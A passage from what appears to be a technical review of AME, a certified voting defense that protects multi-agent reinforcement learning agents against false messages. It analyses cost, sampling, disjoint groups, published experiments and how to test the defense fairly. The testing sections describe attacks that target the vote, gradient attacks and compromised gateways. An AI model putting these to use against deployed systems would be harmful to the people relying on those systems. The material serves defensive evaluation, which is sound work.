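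Later work has extended what smoothing can certify. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean reward under several measures of the attacker's changes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reports that these include the number of altered values, which is the measure closest to AME's. However, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) notes that a smoothed agent's certified reward is well below what the same agent earns without noise, and proposes a training method to raise the certified reward.

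Li and colleagues certify a measure that penalizes variable rewards as well as low ones. It falls between the mean, which can be high despite rare disasters, and AME's worst run, which may be extremely unlikely. They found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified floor, but making them too cautious lowered it.

| Method | What the attacker may change | What the method bounds |
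|---|---|---|
| AME, discrete actions | up to C messages per step, in any way | lowest total reward, if every check passes |
| AME, continuous actions | up to C messages per step, in any way | expected discounted reward |
| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | observations, within one L2 budget per episode | expected total reward |
| CROP (Wu and colleagues) | every observation, within an L2 limit per step | single actions; mean, percentile or lowest total reward |
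| COPA (Wu and colleagues) | a limited number of training recordings | single actions; lowest total reward |
| Team smoothing (Mu and colleagues) | every agent's observations, within an L2 limit per step | each agent's action; lowest team reward |
| Risk-averse smoothing (Li and colleagues) | observations, within one budget per episode | reward with a penalty for variability |

Policy smoothing can't simply replace AME for messages. A FoodCollector message consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, so replacing two messages can change them by an L2 distance of 8 in one step and 113 over 200 steps. Even to guarantee that a 90% chance of success stays above 61%, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 113 to numbers no larger than 1, which would erase the messages.

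## Keeping the number of subsets affordable

AME runs the policy once per step in training, but after deployment the agent runs it once for every subset at each step. Sun and colleagues expect most practical teams to be small enough for this, and nine messages with k = 2 give only 36 subsets. Larger teams can require many more, especially if the designer uses the largest k that meets the clean-majority condition. With 29 messages, three of them false, that k is 5, which gives 118,755 subsets.

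### How fast the count grows

How fast the number of subsets grows depends on what stays fixed as the team gets larger. If the share of false messages stays fixed, the largest k soon stops rising, and the number of subsets grows as a power of n. For example, when 10% of the messages are false, k levels off at 6, so doubling the team multiplies the number of subsets by at least 2^6 = 64.

If the attacker controls a fixed number of senders, k rises in proportion to n and the number of subsets grows exponentially. With a single false message, k can be almost half of n, and each additional teammate nearly doubles the number of subsets.

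| Messages, n | Largest k, 10% false | Subsets | Largest k, one false | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 210 | 4 | 210 |
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 9 | 167,960 |
| 50 | 6 | about 16 million | 24 | about 10^14 |
| 100 | 6 | about 1.2 billion | 49 | about 10^29 |

With two false messages, the number of subsets grows only a little more slowly. With n = 28 the largest k is 8, which gives 3,108,105 subsets, and with n = 50 there are more than 900 billion. The defense needs the most computation when the attacker is weakest, because a weak attacker allows a large k.

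The designer doesn't have to use the largest k, though. With 29 messages, three of them false, lowering k from 5 to 3 cuts the number of subsets from 118,755 to 3,654 and raises the share that are clean from 55% to 71%. The base policy sees two fewer messages at a time, but the agent does 97% less work.

### Fitting the vote into a control step

The votes don't depend on one another, so the agent can run its network on many subsets in a batch. Whether the runs finish in time depends mostly on the size of the network. FoodCollector's network is tiny. If the same design were scaled up to 30 agents, one run would take about 23,000 multiplications, and all 118,755 subsets would take about 2.7 billion. A processor that does 100 billion multiplications a second would need 27 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second. The 3.1 million subsets for n = 28 would take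 about 0.7 seconds, which is too slow.

Much of this work is repeated. The first layer of such a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the agent can calculate the contribution of its own history once and reuse it for every subset. It can do the same for each message in each input position. This saves almost four fifths of the multiplications, and the count of clean subsets remains valid because each stored result depends on only one message.

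For larger networks, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of L0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports that randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 photograph using 100,000 ablated copies on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. An agent with a policy of that size would need more than six seconds to vote over 118,755 subsets. If the policy is a large language model, even 36 subsets are expensive. Running the requests in parallel may keep the delay short, but every agent that votes still pays for 36 answers per decision.

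With discrete actions, the agent can stop as soon as one action has more votes than there are tainted subsets, because that action is then in the benign action set whatever the remaining votes are. In FoodCollector with two false messages, this can happen after 14 of the 28 runs. Stopping early saves at most about half the runs in that case, so large teams would still need too many.

### Drawing subsets at random

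For large teams, Sun and colleagues propose evaluating only D subsets, drawn at random without repeats. The guarantee then holds with a certain probability. Write S for the number of clean subsets and T for the number of tainted ones. For continuous actions, the median is within the benign range if more than half of the drawn subsets are clean, and the probability of this is

Σ (S choose j) (T choose D − j) / (S + T choose D), summed over all j above D/2.

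Each term is the hypergeometric probability of drawing exactly j clean subsets. The table gives the results for eight messages, two of them false.

| Subsets drawn, D | k = 1 (8 subsets) | k = 2 (28 subsets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 57.2% |
| 15 | – | 65.7% |
| 25 | – | 86.1% |
| 26 | – | 72.2% |
| 27 | – | 100% |

Sampling barely helps when the subsets are pairs. Only 15 of the 28 pairs contain no false message, so in a random sample the pairs with a false message are often the majority, and even after 25 runs the guarantee fails 14% of the time. Five runs on single messages are enough for certainty, because at most two of the five messages can be false.

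The table also shows that D should be odd. Adding one subset to an odd number can lower the probability, as the step from 25 to 26 pairs does, although Sun and colleagues write that a larger D raises it. If the agent draws two subsets, for example, both must be clean, because one tainted subset lets the attacker move their midpoint anywhere.

In large teams, sampling works much better because the number of draws needed depends mainly on the share of clean subsets and hardly at all on their total number. With 29 messages, three of them false, about 800 random subsets give a clean majority with 99.9% probability when k = 5, and about 50 are enough when k = 3.

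But if the guarantee holds with 99.9% probability at each step and the draws are independent, the chance that it holds at all 200 steps of a FoodCollector episode is 0.999^200, or about 82%. To reach 99% for the whole episode, the agent needs about 1,300 subsets per step at k = 5, or about 80 at k = 3. The sampled version of AME therefore has the same weakness that Sun and colleagues criticize in randomized ablation.

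All these probabilities also assume that the attacker can't predict the draw. If the agent always skips the same three of the 28 pairs, those pairs involve at most six of the eight senders, so at least two senders appear in none of them. An attacker who corrupts those two leaves all three skipped pairs clean. The other 25 then consist of 12 clean pairs and 13 tainted ones, so the guarantee, which held 86.1% of the time with random draws, always fails. Unless it evaluates every subset, the agent should therefore draw its subsets after the messages arrive, using random numbers that the attacker can't guess.

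### Reading a sampled vote count

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues give a second formula. If the winning action has u votes and u is larger than T, the action is certainly benign, as before. Otherwise, they state that it is benign with probability at least

Σ (T choose j) (S choose D − j) / (S + T choose D), summed over j from 0 to u − 1.

This is the probability that the draw contains fewer than u tainted subsets, in which case at least one of the winner's votes must be clean. But the formula is valid only if u is fixed in advance, and here u is the vote count the agent has just observed, which depends on the draw and on messages the attacker wrote.

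The formula's result can be far off. Suppose there are nine possible actions and the honest messages are confusing, so the 15 clean pairs spread their votes over eight of the actions, with at most two votes each. The attacker makes all 13 tainted pairs choose the ninth. The agent draws five pairs, and four of them agree. For u = 4, the formula gives a probability of 87.8% that their choice is benign, but it must be the attacker's action because no other action has more than two votes. If all five agree, the formula gives 98.7%, although the action is still the attacker's.

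Before the draw, the chance of getting fewer than four tainted pairs was 87.8%. But the agent has since seen the votes, and when honest votes scatter, only coordinated false votes can produce four that agree.

The formula works if the designer fixes the threshold before deployment. For example, the agent might accept an action only if all five sampled pairs choose it. The chance of drawing five tainted pairs is 1.3%, so the agent accepts an action without any clean support on at most 1.3% of all steps on average. The share of accepted actions that are wrong can be much higher. In the example, the agent would rarely accept an action, but every action it accepted would be wrong. Over 200 steps, the limit still allows two or three such mistakes on average.

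The agent can avoid the statistics altogether by checking which senders support an action, as it can when a full vote falls short. If two senders are corrupted and three sampled pairs that share no sender all choose left, then left is benign, however the agent picked the pairs and even if the attacker knew which pairs it would pick. The agent can therefore evaluate subsets that don't overlap first and continue only if too few of them agree.

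### What the tests of D show

In FoodCollector with discrete actions, Sun and colleagues reduced D from 28 to 1, keeping k = 2 and two corrupted senders. The reward under attack fell as D decreased. But even with D = 1, where the agent acts on one random pair of messages without a vote, it earned much more under attack than the undefended agent.

This is plausible because a random pair of messages avoids both false ones 53.6% of the time, or on about 107 of 200 steps, while an undefended agent reads both at every step. A FoodCollector agent that takes a wrong step can usually correct it on the next one, so acting on only true messages a little more than half the time may be enough to reach the food. The base policy also acted on one random pair throughout training.

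The test shows that the agent resists these attacks in this environment, but it doesn't provide a certificate. On the other 93 steps, the messages the policy sees include a false one, and there are no other votes to override the resulting action. If a single bad action could cause a crash, the same agent would be unsafe, since the chance of 200 clean draws in a row is practically zero. A designer might still accept a small D, without claiming a guarantee, where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

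### Voting over disjoint groups

Instead of sampling, the agent can divide its senders into non-overlapping groups of k and run the policy once per group, which takes n/k runs, rounded down. Each corrupted sender can affect only its own group's vote, so the median stays within the benign range as long as fewer than half of the groups contain a corrupted sender. The guarantee holds with certainty, even if the attacker knows the grouping.

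Voting over disjoint groups of k messages tolerates roughly n/(2k) corrupted senders out of n. Voting over all subsets of size k tolerates at most about 0.69n/k, which is up to 39% more. With 29 messages and k = 5, five disjoint groups (with four senders left over) tolerate two attackers and take five runs. Tolerating a third attacker at the same k by evaluating every subset takes 118,755 runs.

The designer can also defend against the third attacker by making the groups smaller. To withstand C corrupted senders, the agent needs 2C + 1 groups, which here means seven groups of four. The table compares the two approaches for the same number of attackers.

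| Messages, n | False, C | Largest k, all subsets | Runs | Largest k, disjoint groups | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 167,960 | 6 | 3 |
| 28 | 2 | 8 | 3,108,105 | 5 | 5 |
| 29 | 3 | 5 | 118,755 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | about 1.2 billion | 4 | 21 |

For eight messages, evaluating every pair takes only 28 runs and keeps k at 2, so the agent may as well do it. For 29 messages, using disjoint groups gives up one message per decision but saves nearly all the computation.

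The idea of using parts that don't overlap comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, where Levine and Feizi applied it to training examples. They also calculated how much this helps the attacker in an example where 200 of 60,000 labels are false and each classifier uses 50 labels. The attacker reaches 15.4% of the classifiers with random subsets and at most 16.7% with disjoint parts. The difference is small because a random subset rarely contains two false labels. When one does, the second label adds nothing to the attack. The difference is larger for messages. With 29 messages, three of them false, and k = 5, the attacker reaches 45% of all subsets but can reach three of the five disjoint groups, or 60%.

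Results on training data suggest that this loss need not be decisive. Bagging, a close relative of *Deep Partition Aggregation*, trains classifiers on independently drawn random subsets instead of disjoint parts and gives only probabilistic bounds (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results for the two methods on CIFAR-10 with ten false training examples. Disjoint parts certified more than 46% of the test images with no chance of error, while random subsets certified less than 40% with a 0.1% chance of error. The comparison is only approximate because the two methods assume slightly different attackers.

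Hammoudeh and Lowd apply the same idea to the inputs of a model, which is closer to AME. In their Feature Partition Aggregation, each of several models receives its own fixed set of inputs. One motivating example is a sensor network in which each input comes from a different sensor and an attacker controls some of them. On CIFAR-10, 115 models took 7.3 milliseconds to certify an image, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation. The median certificate was also larger, at 13 pixels instead of 10, though accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.4% instead of 64.7%. On MNIST, the median certificate was 12 pixels instead of 10, but accuracy was 87.2% instead of 93.1%.

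Part of this improvement came from a better way of counting votes. With a simple vote, the median certificates were 11 and 9 pixels, about the same as for randomized ablation. Hammoudeh and Lowd then added a run-off between the two labels with the most votes. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first voted for another label also count. An agent with discrete actions could hold the same kind of run-off using its network's score for each action, and might then prove more often that an attack did not change its action.

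Hammoudeh and Lowd train each model separately, and training 115 of them took about ten times as long as training the single network for randomized ablation. AME trains only one base policy, on random subsets of k messages. That policy can handle any group of k messages, so a designer can switch from voting over all subsets to voting over disjoint groups without retraining.

How the designer groups the messages matters more than it does when voting over all subsets, because messages in different groups never reach the policy together. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend giving each model about the same amount of information. For photographs, they spread each model's pixels evenly across the image, because neighboring pixels show nearly the same thing. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups, but made no consistent difference on tables of unrelated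 measurements.

A team of robots can do the equivalent by putting robots that watch the same area into different groups, so that each group sees the whole arena. If four senders know the map and four know the agent's position, each pair should contain one of each kind. Security may call for a different arrangement. If five vehicles run the same software and an attacker is likely to get into all of them or none, putting them in one group limits the damage to a single vote.

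### Letting the groups overlap a little

A defense can use more subsets than a handful of groups without using every possible subset. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to training data in Finite Aggregation. They cut the data into smaller parts and give each part to d classifiers instead of one, while each classifier still sees as much data as before. This takes d times as many classifiers. A false example now affects d votes, but some of those classifiers may already have voted for the attacker's preferred label, so the attacker gains less from changing them. By checking which votes each part can influence, and using 32 times as many classifiers, they certified up to 3.05 percentage points more images on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs.

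Hammoudeh and Lowd found a similar pattern for inputs. With 25 groups on CIFAR-10, overlapping groups did better than random disjoint ones by up to 3.5 points, but spreading the pixels evenly without overlap usually did better still. Gains may also be limited in theory, at least for training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learner.

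In a small team, however, a slight advantage can decide whether the guarantee covers another attacker. Each FoodCollector sender appears in 7 of the 28 pairs. Two corrupted senders share one pair, so together they taint 13, one fewer than half, and leave a clean majority. With four disjoint pairs, two corrupted senders can taint two of the four, so the guarantee covers only one corrupted sender.

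For larger teams, the designer can draw a random list of subsets once, before deployment, and check it against every possible group of corrupted senders. With 29 messages, three of them false, there are 3,654 such groups. If every group taints fewer than half of the listed subsets, the agent can use the list at every step, and the guarantee is certain even if the attacker knows the list. A random list of 1,301 subsets with k = 5 passes this check roughly four times out of five. If it fails, the designer draws another.

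The 1,301 subsets of five messages protect against three attackers, as all 118,755 subsets do, with about 1% of the computation. But seven disjoint groups of four messages also protect against three attackers, and they need only seven runs. The larger design is worthwhile only if a fifth message improves the policy's decisions enough to justify 186 times the computation. The designer can check this by training a policy for each size and comparing them.

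## Testing the defense under attack

The certified limit on the damage an attacker can do is often so loose that only experiments can show how much reward an agent keeps. Sun and colleagues tested the defense in FoodCollector (with both discrete and continuous actions), in InventoryManager, and in the task where nine agents classify a handwritten digit. They used k = 2 throughout and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. They published the main results as graphs, which clearly show how the agents rank but not the exact differences between them.

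### The original experiments

In FoodCollector and InventoryManager, the attackers tried to mislead one chosen agent, and Sun and colleagues measured that agent's reward. They compared AME with an undefended agent that reads every message, a silent agent that learned to act without messages, and an agent hardened by adversarial training. In the adversarial training, they alternated between training two attackers and training the agent against them.

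Some of the attacks follow fixed rules. In FoodCollector, the attacker sets each of the eight numbers in a message to 1 or −1 at random. In InventoryManager, it distorts the demand a distributor has seen. If the true figures for the three products are 18, 8 and 4, one attack shuffles them, another swaps the highest with the lowest to give 4, 8 and 18, and a third mirrors them around their average of 10 to give 2, 12 and 16.

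Sun and colleagues trained other attackers with PPO, the same algorithm they used to train the agents, and rewarded them whenever the chosen agent lost reward. In FoodCollector, these adaptive attackers got as much training as the agents.

The undefended agent's rewards fell sharply under attack, and under learned attacks it sometimes did worse than the silent agent. Adversarial training did not help. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent could not adapt because there were many senders, any of them might be corrupted, and the false messages were far from the true ones. With AME, the reward under one or two attackers stayed close to the reward without an attack. Three attackers are more than the setting k = 2 covers, but AME still did much better than the undefended and adversarially trained agents. In FoodCollector, AME also gave stable rewards when combined with QMIX instead of PPO.

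The digit task differs in that the agents learn what to put in their messages, which are lists of 32 numbers, and the attackers alter messages to all nine agents. The agents' outputs are averaged to decide the digit. Learned attacks again misled the undefended and adversarially trained teams, while AME stayed fairly accurate. Even the undefended team coped with a few random false messages, but when six of the eight messages were false, its accuracy dropped a lot while AME still did well.

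The guarantee can't explain that last result, because with six false messages only one of the 28 pairs is clean. A more likely explanation is that random messages don't push in a common direction, so their errors partly cancel out. An attacker who coordinated the six messages would probably have done far more damage.

### How strong the attackers were

The result with three attackers in FoodCollector also shows that the trained attackers could not steer every vote their messages tainted. Three false messages taint 18 of the 28 pairs, and the other ten can't outvote them. An attacker that controlled all 18 votes could therefore choose the agent's action at every step, but the agent kept much of its reward.

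There are two possible reasons. The base policy may be hard to steer when a false message is paired with a true one, which would be a real strength of the defense. Or a better attacker could have steered it, and PPO failed to find that attacker. Reward alone can't distinguish these explanations, but counting how many tainted pairs voted for the attacker's preferred action could.

The second reason is plausible because these attackers were limited. Each based its message only on its own observations, so it could not react to the honest messages or the votes. Sun and colleagues call the learned attacker white-box, meaning it knows the victim's reward, and consider it a worst case because reinforcement learning can in theory find the best attack. But voting makes learning harder. If 27 of the 28 pairs agree, almost no change to a single message affects the action, so the attacker tries thousands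 of messages and sees no difference in its reward.

In InventoryManager, the attacks were weaker still. All three rules keep the distributor's total demand unchanged, and the learned attacker had to divide the same total among the three products, so no attacker reported an extremely large demand. This restriction hardly matters for AME with one or two attackers, because the median ignores extreme values, but it probably made the undefended agent look better than it would against an unrestricted attacker. With three attackers, most pairs include an attacker's message and an extreme report could move the median, so the test provides little evidence about that case.

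Sun and colleagues also report rewards but not how often the winning action exceeded the vote threshold, so readers can't tell whether the discrete-action agents acted with a certificate on nearly every step or almost none.

### An independent comparison

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much less favorable results in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*. They tested AME on four tasks: a StarCraft II battle with nine agents, navigation to landmarks with seven, a traffic junction with ten, and a chase after moving prey with eight. Their agents also learn when to communicate and with whom. One of the two methods they used for this is T2MAC, in which agents write messages for particular teammates, choose when to send them, and rely on trusted partners (*T2MAC*, 2024).

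Ma and colleagues' own defense, DMAC, is based on the observation that such agents rely heavily on a few channels. With T2MAC, 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to find and block the most important channels, then retrains the agents with those channels blocked so that they learn to use others too. DMAC does not provide a certificate. The table shows how often the T2MAC teams completed their task.

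| Attack | Defense | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 81.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| None | AME | 82.2% | 88.3% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| None | message filter of Xue and colleagues | 80.9% | 84.9% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| None | DMAC | 83.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned | none | 27.8% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 37.9% |
| Learned | AME | 37.6% | 42.4% | 50.8% | 40.5% |
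| Learned | message filter | 33.2% | 39.8% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Learned | DMAC | 60.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 66.3% |
| Random messages | none | 32.1% | 37.7% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Random messages | AME | 39.3% | 48.2% | 53.5% | 43.7% |
| Random messages | message filter | 36.7% | 42.6% | 49.1% | 40.2% |
| Random messages | DMAC | 69.9% | 70.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |

AME helped in every case, and always more than the message filter, but not by much. In StarCraft, the undefended team lost 53 points under the learned attack, and the team with AME lost 45. Results were similar with I2C, the other communication method, where AME raised the success rate under the learned attack from 22.4% to 33.9% in StarCraft, from 24.3% to 38.1% in navigation, from 37.7% to 43.6% in traffic and from 32.5% to 37.2% in the chase. DMAC reached 58.3% to 67.3%.

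It's hard to relate these numbers to the guarantee because the main text gives neither k nor the number of false messages. If every teammate sends a message and k = 2, the clean-majority condition allows two false messages in StarCraft and traffic but only one in the other two tasks, so the guarantee could cover an attack in one task but not in another. The problem is worse when agents choose their partners, because fewer messages may arrive. If only three arrive at some step and two are false, no choice of k satisfies the condition.

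Without an attack, AME slightly increased the success rate in all eight combinations of task and communication method, even though small subsets usually reduce performance. Ma and colleagues may have used a large k, which would make the vote behave much like the undefended policy. That would explain both the good results without an attack and the weak protection under one. This is only a guess, and AME may simply not reduce performance on these tasks.

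The learned attack also wasn't always stronger than random messages. In the traffic task, the undefended T2MAC team fell to 43.6% under random messages and 45.8% under the learned attack. Unless the two attacks altered different numbers of messages, training did not find the worst attack even against agents with no defense.

Still, the comparison points to a weakness in AME, which needs several messages that support the same decision. Agents that rely on a few busy channels don't provide them. DMAC spreads communication out, which should help AME too. Ma and colleagues compared the two defenses but did not combine them, and the combination seems worth testing.

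### Small changes to every message

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object to AME's assumption that most channels are clean, arguing that in practice all channels can suffer interference. Their method, CroMAC, assumes that every message may change, but only slightly, and computes how far such changes could move the agent's estimate of each action's value.

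They tested AME under that assumption. The gradient attack in the table uses the agent's own network to find the most harmful small change to each message. All figures are success rates.

| Task | Method | No attack | Random changes | Gradient attack | Gradient attack, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | AME | 98% | 93% | 62% | 10% |
| Hallway | CroMAC | 93% | 91% | 91% | 66% |
| Foraging | AME | 77% | 72% | 47% | 29% |
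| Foraging | CroMAC | 71% | 72% | 64% | 30% |
| Traffic | AME | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Traffic | CroMAC | 31% | 46% | 37% | 32% |
| StarCraft | AME | 38% | 52% | 38% | 43% |
| StarCraft | CroMAC | 65% | 64% | 59% | 34% |

AME's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that change every message, so its poor results under the gradient attack don't contradict the guarantee. They do show that this limitation matters in practice, at least in Hallway, where agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment.

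Hallway and the foraging task would have been unsuitable for AME under any attack. Each has three agents, so each agent receives two messages. With k = 1 there are two votes, which tie whenever they disagree, and with k = 2 there is no defense. In the foraging task, only one agent can see the map, so the others also depend on a single sender.

A defense can lose little success under attack and still perform badly. In the traffic results, AME succeeded 12% of the time both without an attack and under the gradient attack, so the attack caused no measured loss, but the agents failed 88% of the time either way. The figures are also imprecise. The 62% in Hallway, for example, has an uncertainty of 31 points over five training runs.

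### A random number of false messages

In their tests with five agents, Yu and colleagues used a different attack, falsifying each message with a fixed probability, so the number of false messages varied from step to step. An agent with four incoming messages can tolerate at most one false message, and only with k = 1. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being false, two or more are false on about 5% of steps. At 30%, this rises to about 35% of steps. A graph of performance against attack probability therefore mixes steps that the guarantee covers with steps that it doesn't.

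The attacks included adding random noise, picking the most harmful of ten random messages, and two gradient attacks. The experiments used five trained models for each setting and 500 episodes per test. The attacker tried either to make the best action less likely or to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible. The second goal doesn't apply to AME, presumably because a vote produces a single action rather than probabilities, so the comparison with AME left it out.

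Voting defenses are generally difficult to test because an attack designed for ordinary networks may fail simply for lack of a useful gradient. A small change to one message usually leaves the vote count unchanged, so the gradient of the final action is zero and the attack cannot make progress.

### Running a fair test

A tester should first record n, k and C, and whether the attacker controls the same senders throughout or can switch at every step. If senders can stay silent, the tester must also decide how to count the silent ones. Without these details, nobody can tell afterwards whether a failure happened under conditions the guarantee covers.

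The test should then run the attack with every number of false messages, from zero to well beyond the number the defense covers. The table shows how the theoretical guarantee changes for eight messages and k = 2, assuming discrete actions and an attacker who can steer every tainted vote.

| False messages | Clean pairs | Tainted pairs | Clean votes one action needs so that tainted votes alone can't win |
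|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | not possible |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | not possible |

Within the range the proof covers, the tester can check it directly. A simulator knows the true messages, so it can run the base policy on all subsets of them and list the resulting benign actions. Whenever the winning action's votes exceed the threshold, that action must be on the list. With continuous actions, the median must lie within the range of benign actions at every step. Any violation means the program has a bug or the attacker has broken one of the proof's assumptions, for example by planting false messages in the agent's memory.

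Beyond the range the certificate covers, there is no guarantee to verify, so tests measure how quickly performance falls. Good results there are welcome, but they depend on the attacker as much as on the defense.

#### Attacking the vote itself

The attacker should know about the vote and target it. With two false messages among eight, 13 pairs contain at least one false message. Twelve of these also contain a true message, and one contains both false ones. A useful attack picks a target action and searches for the two false messages that win that action the most votes across all 13 pairs. Since the vote has no gradients, the attack should use the sum of the gradients of the base policy's scores on each pair.

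Two ideas from Standen and colleagues are useful for testing the defense. They point out that an attack that only changes the agent's action may do little harm, because the agent often has another action that is nearly as good. One of their attacks therefore pushes the agent toward the action it considers worst, and another balances the harm an action would do against the chance of inducing it. They choose which messages to alter by measuring how strongly each one affects the agent, and this did at least as much damage as a random choice in almost all the scenarios they tested. For AME with eight messages, the tester can instead try all 28 pairs of senders.

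A second, harsher test lets the attacker control votes directly instead of sending messages. At each step, the attacker picks two senders and an action, and the simulator gives that action all 13 tainted votes. FoodCollector has nine discrete actions, so the attacker has 252 options, which reinforcement learning can explore much more easily than the 16 continuous numbers in two messages. If the agent still does well, real messages are unlikely to do much more damage, provided that training has found a strong attack. If the agent does badly in this test but well against real messages, its safety depends on the base policy being hard to steer, which no certificate covers.

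With continuous actions, the attacker can instead set all 13 tainted results to any values. If it sets them all to the lowest possible value, the median of the 28 results is the midpoint between the lowest and second-lowest clean results. Setting them to middle values can do more damage, for example when a robot has to steer around an obstacle, so the test should let the attacker try both.

Each defense also needs its own attacker, trained from scratch for the same number of steps. Reusing an attack trained on the undefended agent would favor every defense that behaves differently from that agent. The attackers should include one that switches senders between steps, if the definition allows it, and one that makes the agent alternate between two certified actions, since a certificate for each action doesn't prevent either attack.

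#### What to measure

The results should give the actual reward, rather than the reward lost, for every combination of defense and attack, including no attack. They should also include the worst episodes, because the average can hide rare disasters. If none of 500 episodes ends in a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (with 95% confidence), and this bound applies only to the attack tested.

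For discrete actions, the tester should also report the share of steps on which the winning action exceeds the vote threshold, and the share of episodes in which it does so at every step. An agent may earn a high reward but rarely have a certificate, so its designer can't guarantee how it will do against another attacker. An agent can also have valid certificates but earn a poor reward, if the base policy makes bad decisions from two messages. Continuous actions have no vote threshold to check, but the width of the benign range is a good substitute because it limits how far an attack can move the action.

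Finally, the comparison needs a silent agent, trained with the same algorithm for just as long. Yuan and colleagues included one, which did worst in all their tasks, but Ma and colleagues did not include one in their tables. When an attack brings the T2MAC team defended by AME down to 37.6% in StarCraft, a reader can't tell whether the team would have done better by ignoring the messages.

The silent agent is also a useful baseline for deciding whether a defense is worth the drop in score when there is no attack. Suppose an undefended agent scores 92 without an attack and 20 under one, an agent with AME scores 85 and 80, and a silent agent always scores 60. AME has a higher average score than no defense when attacks occur in more than about 10% of episodes. Above about 44%, even the silent agent has a higher average than the undefended one.

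## Checking whether the method fits a system

Training a policy and an attacker for every candidate design takes a lot of computation. A designer can first rule out many unsuitable systems by checking what the senders know, what they have in common, whether they repeat each other's reports, and whether the agent's decisions can be counted.

### Do several senders know the same thing?

AME's vote favors information that many senders share, and Sun and colleagues assume that honest messages usually overlap. Hazard reports often don't, because the first agent to see a hazard is initially the only one that knows about it. Suppose one of a robot's eight teammates has seen a hole in the road ahead. The robot votes over pairs of messages, and its base policy takes a detour whenever either message mentions the hole. Seven of the 28 pairs include the report, so even without an attack the vote is 21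 to 7 for driving straight on. If the designer allows for two false messages, 14 votes are enough for an action certificate. The robot therefore drives into the hole with a valid certificate, because clean pairs do support that action.

The table shows how many senders must know about the hole. The last column assumes that two of the eight senders are lying and that the attacker can turn every pair containing one of their messages into a vote for driving on.

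| Honest senders that report the hole | Votes for a detour, no attack | Votes for a detour, two liars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 |

Three senders who have seen the hole are enough when there is no attack, but with two liars, five of the six honest senders must have seen it, because four only produce a tie.

Other voting defenses face a similar limit. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) defend language models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They argue that a reliable answer is possible only if the honest passages that contain the answer outnumber the malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't answer from the passages alone.

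A designer can test whether decisions depend on a single sender by running the undefended policy in a simulator on true messages, then removing one message at a time. If removing a message changes the action, the decision depended on that message's sender. The designer should then compare the voting policy with the undefended one on only those steps, because they may be rare and have little effect on the average reward over all steps.

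Over time, enough teammates can come to report a hazard if it stays put and senders keep repeating what they have seen. Suppose each of the eight teammates has a 10% chance of passing the hole at each step, independently of the others. After eight steps, the chance that at least three have seen it is just over 90%. The designer can shorten the wait by giving the robots overlapping routes. Neither waiting nor overlapping routes helps with a hazard that moves, such as another vehicle.

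Another option is to take hazard reports out of the vote. If a needless detour does little harm, the robot can make one whenever any sender reports a hazard. Liars can waste its time, but they can't hide a hazard that an honest teammate has reported. If false alarms are a bigger problem, the robot can wait for C + 1 reports, at least one of which must be honest, but then it again ignores a teammate that is the only one to know about a hazard.

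### Can one failure corrupt several senders?

C is the number of corrupted messages, and one intruder may be responsible for several of them. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, note that when different parties run the agents, a malicious party controls all of its own agents. A designer should therefore list what the senders share, such as an operator, a software version, a type of sensor or a network provider, and set C to at least the size of the largest group that could fail together.

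*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) works out this rule for messages that an intermediary alters on the way. Many agents communicate through commercial gateways that decrypt each message before passing it on, so whoever controls a gateway can rewrite the messages. MIRROR sends the same message over several routes and accepts it only if more than half the routes deliver the same fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider. If the five routes are split two, two and one among three providers, the message survives the loss of any single provider.

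Suppose eight senders use four gateways, two on each. One compromised gateway then corrupts two messages (C = 2), and the designer can use AME with subsets of two messages. With three gateways, split three, three and two, C rises to 3 and only single messages meet the clean-majority condition. With two gateways of four senders each, no subset size meets it.

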